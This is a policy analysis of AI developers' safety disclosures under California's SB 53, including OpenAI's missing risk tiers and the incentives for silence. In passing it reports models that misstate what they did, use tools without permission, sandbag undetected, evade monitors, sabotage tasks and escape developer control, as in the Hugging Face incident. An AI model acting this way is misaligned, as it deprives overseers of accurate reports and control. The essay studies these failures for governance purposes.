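If developers finish their tests before release, the unraveling argument also applies to the publication date, and all but the worst should publish on the first day. A fixed date for everyone would remove this pressure to publish early, but it would also stop developers from choosing a convenient moment. The British lawmakers asked Google to set a fixed timetable and to define deployment as the moment when the public can first use a model. Google's practice is to withhold the full report until a model leaves its preview stage, and Google decides when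 that happens.

No one seems to have published a measurement of the users, revenue or share value that Google lost through either delay. Google's *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro*, which announced a paid preview, mentioned "incredible developer enthusiasm and early adoption", but a company's own announcement is poor evidence of what customers would have done with more information. Usage figures would also be hard to interpret, because Google published the Deep Think results on the day it launched Gemini 3.1 Pro, and added the dangerous-ability results for Gemini 2.5 Pro just after releasing an updated version of that model. A rise in use after either date could have come from the better product.

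### Bad news about a model that nobody can buy

OpenAI appeared to do the opposite in September 2026, when it disclosed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report that drew on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was less lazy than its predecessor, but worse at telling users honestly what it had or hadn't done and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. It sometimes used outside tools without permission when this might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and getting it to persist when a task becomes difficult.

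In the disclosure models, a bad result hurts a developer because buyers pay less for the product. OpenAI had no sales of GPT-6.1 Astra to lose, so under these models it had little reason to hide the result. Disclosure could even help its other products. If the cancellation convinced buyers that OpenAI never releases a model that scores below 30, they would expect its released models to average 65 instead of 50. Explaining the cancellation may also have been better than letting customers and investors guess why an expected model had not appeared.

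The disclosure still carried some risk, because it revealed a setback to rivals and could have made customers wonder whether OpenAI's existing models had milder versions of the same faults. It therefore shows that OpenAI will sometimes discuss a poor safety result in public, but not that it would publish an equally poor result for a model on sale.

xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 is a better test, because xAI did sell it. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on a test named MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released the coding model with a score of 71.9% and argued that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. A high rate of lying has no obvious appeal to customers. But xAI had just named MASK in its own framework, so leaving out the score would have looked very suspicious, and this is the situation in which the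 unraveling argument predicts that even a bad result will come out.

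## California's disclosure law and OpenAI's missing risk ratings

In August 2025, no law required xAI to follow its own rule about MASK scores. Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a summary of their risk assessments with each new model.

### What developers must publish

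SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers of these models if they and their affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

The text of the statute is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A large developer's framework must describe how it defines and tests for dangerous abilities, how it reduces the risks and how it uses outside evaluators. By the day it releases a new or substantially modified model, the developer must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. The report must summarize:

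- the assessments of catastrophic risk that the developer carried out under its framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- any other steps the developer took to follow the framework

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

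The deadline would have ruled out Google's 45-day delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro, if that model was large enough for the law to cover. A developer could not easily avoid the deadline by calling a model experimental, because the law counts a model as released once outsiders can use it, unless their access is mainly for developing or evaluating it.

A developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million.

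The law leaves much voluntary. It doesn't list any tests that developers must run or set any level of danger they must report. It encourages but doesn't require them to match industry best practice in what they disclose. Smaller companies that train frontier models need to publish only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers send assessments of models they use internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have required audits from 2030, according to another California State Assembly analysis, but the final law does not.

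Developers may also redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

### Three system cards without risk tiers

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its risk tiers run from 1 to 3, with 3 the most dangerous.

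In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not assigned tiers in the system cards for its major releases since May: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, pointed out that SB 53 lets companies choose their own rules and only requires them to follow those rules.

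OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with the law, and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The system cards use that framework's ratings. OpenAI rated the preview models High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and repeated these ratings in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical, the highest level, for cybersecurity. OpenAI therefore published ratings under its voluntary framework, but not under the one it adopted to comply with SB 53.

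### What the missing tiers could mean

OpenAI may not have assigned any tiers, may have assigned them and kept them private, or may believe it covered the same risks under other headings. The most likely explanation depends on the risk.

| Risk | Tiers in the framework | Closest result in the system cards |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 1 to 3 | High for GPT-5.6, Critical for GPT-6 Astra |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 1 to 3 | High for GPT-5.6 (biological and chemical only) |
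| Harmful manipulation | None defined | No rating |
| Loss of control | 1 to 3, mostly "exploratory" | Self-improvement rating, tests of alignment and monitoring |

OpenAI left out Astra's cyberattack tier, but the omission hides almost nothing. A model belongs in Tier 3 if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's published description of Astra's abilities uses nearly the same words, so a reader can work out the tier.

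OpenAI probably had no tier to publish for manipulation. It was still in the early stages of deciding how to assess this risk, and thought that monitoring a model after release might work better than testing it beforehand. SB 53 also may not require a result for manipulation, because its definition of catastrophic risk does not mention it.

Loss of control is the hardest case. The Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework does not assess it. This is only partly right, because OpenAI's new framework treats self-improvement as one source of loss of control, and the Preparedness Framework rates self-improvement, where GPT-5.6 was below the High level.

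The Astra card also contains a lot of other evidence, some of it unfavourable. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning revealed. When testers told it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

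These findings narrow the choice to Tier 1 or Tier 2. Tier 1 describes a model that deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. Tier 2 describes one that roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can "reliably evade detection" in a variety of tests. Astra evaded some monitors some of the time, so a reader could argue for either tier. OpenAI has the full results and could make a better judgement, but it does not give one in the card.

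OpenAI should have assigned Astra a loss-of-control tier before releasing it. According to its framework, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and reviews the tiers for each risk before accepting the remaining risk. So it either had a loss-of-control tier for Astra and did not publish it, or did not assign one and may have broken its framework.

Although OpenAI withheld a tier, it published the Critical rating and the evidence that Astra could evade monitors, both of which could worry customers. It most likely considered these results sufficient, though it may also have wanted to avoid an official-looking verdict on loss of control so soon after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

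### How a framework can keep readers uncertain

If OpenAI had not published its framework, few people would have noticed that its system cards lacked risk tiers. The framework listed the risks to look for, so the Midas Project could compare it with each card.

But OpenAI wrote the commitment itself, and it is looser than Nolan and Forlini's account suggests. In the framework, OpenAI says it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", whereas they report that it promised to assign every new model a tier for each risk. OpenAI also promises to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports, but does not specifically promise to publish the tiers. It could argue that rating loss of control was not yet practicable, or that the Astra card's sections on alignment and monitoring were an adequate summary. SB 53 does not settle the question, because it requires "summaries"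 without saying what they must contain.

Uncertainty about headings can make silence more valuable to a developer. In the running example, silence is worth 24 if buyers know that 90% of developers have assessed a risk. Now suppose a third of those developers report their results, good or bad, under another heading, where buyers don't look. Only 60% of developers can then hide a result, so the value of silence rises to 38.7, even though just as many developers have run the test.

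Gallagher reports that Anthropic also has a separate framework for complying with SB 53, which it published shortly before the law took effect. The framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while Anthropic's more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance, because the company made the legal framework easy to satisfy.

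*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains the reasoning behind this approach. Companies know the most about the technology, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be. OpenAI's missing tiers suggest that officials can't check a claim if the framework doesn't say clearly what the company will publish.

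### What California and OpenAI did next

California does not appear to have taken any public action under SB 53 over the missing tiers, though it could still be looking into them privately. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation after the Midas Project complained in February about GPT-5.3-Codex. That dispute concerned safeguards more than disclosure.

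The California Attorney General's November suit against OpenAI cites unfair-competition and nuisance law on its title page, not SB 53, though it does accuse OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies. It also reveals that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. These incidents do not show which tier a released model belongs in, but they concern the risk for which a tier would have been most informative.

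SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but this duty is narrow. The state said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold, according to Mission Local. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

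OpenAI seems to have kept to its interpretation. By September 29 it had corrected and expanded the Astra card several times, but the change log lists no added tiers. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, again lists a Preparedness assessment in its contents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached High for self-improvement. So OpenAI was still willing to publish some unfavourable evidence about loss of control under another heading.

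### How the law affects each cause of silence

SB 53 reduces uncertainty about whether a developer has run a test if the developer's framework names that test. The developer must then run it and summarize the result, so buyers can put q close to 1. If the result is missing, the developer has either withheld it or failed to run a test it had promised. The law reduces uncertainty much less for tests that a framework leaves out or describes vaguely.

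The ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk also makes a developer's assurances more credible. Six weeks after the law came into force, Google told critics that it had tested Deep Think, so it had more to lose by lying than it would have a year earlier. The law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

Penalties affect silent developers differently depending on why they are silent. Under the table's assumptions, a developer hiding a test result expects to pay the state a fixed penalty, while an untested developer pays nothing.

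| | Uncertain testing (q = 0.75) | Disclosure cost (c = 16.7) | Naive buyers (χ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold without a penalty | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Threshold with an expected penalty of 5 points | 28.5 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| Expected penalty needed to stop all hiding | 50 | 16.7 | 25 |

A penalty works best when developers stay silent because disclosure costs them money, since it directly offsets what they save. It works worst when buyers can't tell whether a silent developer has tested its model, because buyers think better of silent developers as fewer of them hide results. If nobody hid results, buyers would value a silent developer's model at 50, so a developer with a result of zero would still have 50 points to gain by hiding it.

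The penalties in SB 53 are tiny by this standard. Gallagher compares the $1 million maximum with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. If buyers' opinion of safety, across its whole range from 0 to 100, affects 1% of that valuation, each point is worth $73 million and the maximum penalty is worth less than 0.02 points. The original $10 million would have been worth less than 0.2. Bad publicity and the risk of a wider investigation probably deter large developers more than the fine.

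A duty to publish can also backfire if the main drawback of publishing is that rivals react. In Ding's example, if every laboratory with a dangerous finding had to issue a public warning, the rival would always speed up, making an accident more likely. SB 53 reduces this danger by allowing redactions and keeping internal assessments confidential. But Arnold and Llerena expect that the models developers use internally will usually be more capable than their public ones, so the public may learn least about the most dangerous models.

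The law helps naive buyers only if they read the results or hear about them from someone else. Suppose half of buyers never look at system cards and value every model at 50. A developer that publishes a result of 10 still gets an average valuation of 30. Buyers who open a card may still miss what it leaves out. Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT-5.6: The System Card* that Anthropic's cards contain many things that OpenAI's lack, but few customers would compare the two.

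A tier from 1 to 3 would be easier for these buyers to understand than a long chapter on monitoring, but a customer can't assume that Tier 2 means the same thing at different companies. SB 53 lets each company define its own scale, even though the legislature's introductory findings call for "standardized" reporting.

### Whether a duty to publish discourages testing

In theory, developers have less reason to run a test if they must publish a bad result. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a law makes companies report only the assessments they carry out, and sets no minimum standard for them, companies will be tempted to skip assessments or do them less thoroughly. SB 53 has this weakness, because it requires developers to report results only from assessments done under their own frameworks.

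Requiring developers to follow their frameworks partly solves the problem, since a developer that skips a promised test breaks the law. But it also gives developers a reason to promise less. They can write a vague framework at the start, or change it later if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Developers may also be tempted to give their models lower ratings. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original scaling policy, as saying the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. The pressure came from the safeguards a high rating would have triggered, not from having to publish the rating. But a law that makes such commitments binding could increase that pressure.

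There is little sign so far that SB 53 has reduced testing by the largest developers. OpenAI added a new set of alignment tests for Astra, and the contents list of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* includes outside evaluations by Britain's AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. This is weak evidence, because the Hugging Face attack had given OpenAI a strong reason to test more. Developers also need many safety results for their own work. The law probably most discourages expensive tests of unfamiliar risks, which a company can easily leave out of its framework.

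New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 resemble California's law. Arnold and Llerena describe the reporting duties in all three states as light, and all three define a critical safety incident the same way. The main difference they discuss is how freely officials can share findings about internal models. They criticize some states, such as Illinois, for restricting this. Sharing the findings more widely would make the assessments more useful, but would not stop a company from choosing an easy test.

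A legal minimum for testing would address that problem more directly. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball's counterargument that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to choose the best standards. A more modest rule could require developers to list on each system card every risk in their own framework, and for each one to give a result, explain a redaction or state that they did not assess it. Readers could then tell an untested model from one with a withheld result, and developers would still choose their own tests.
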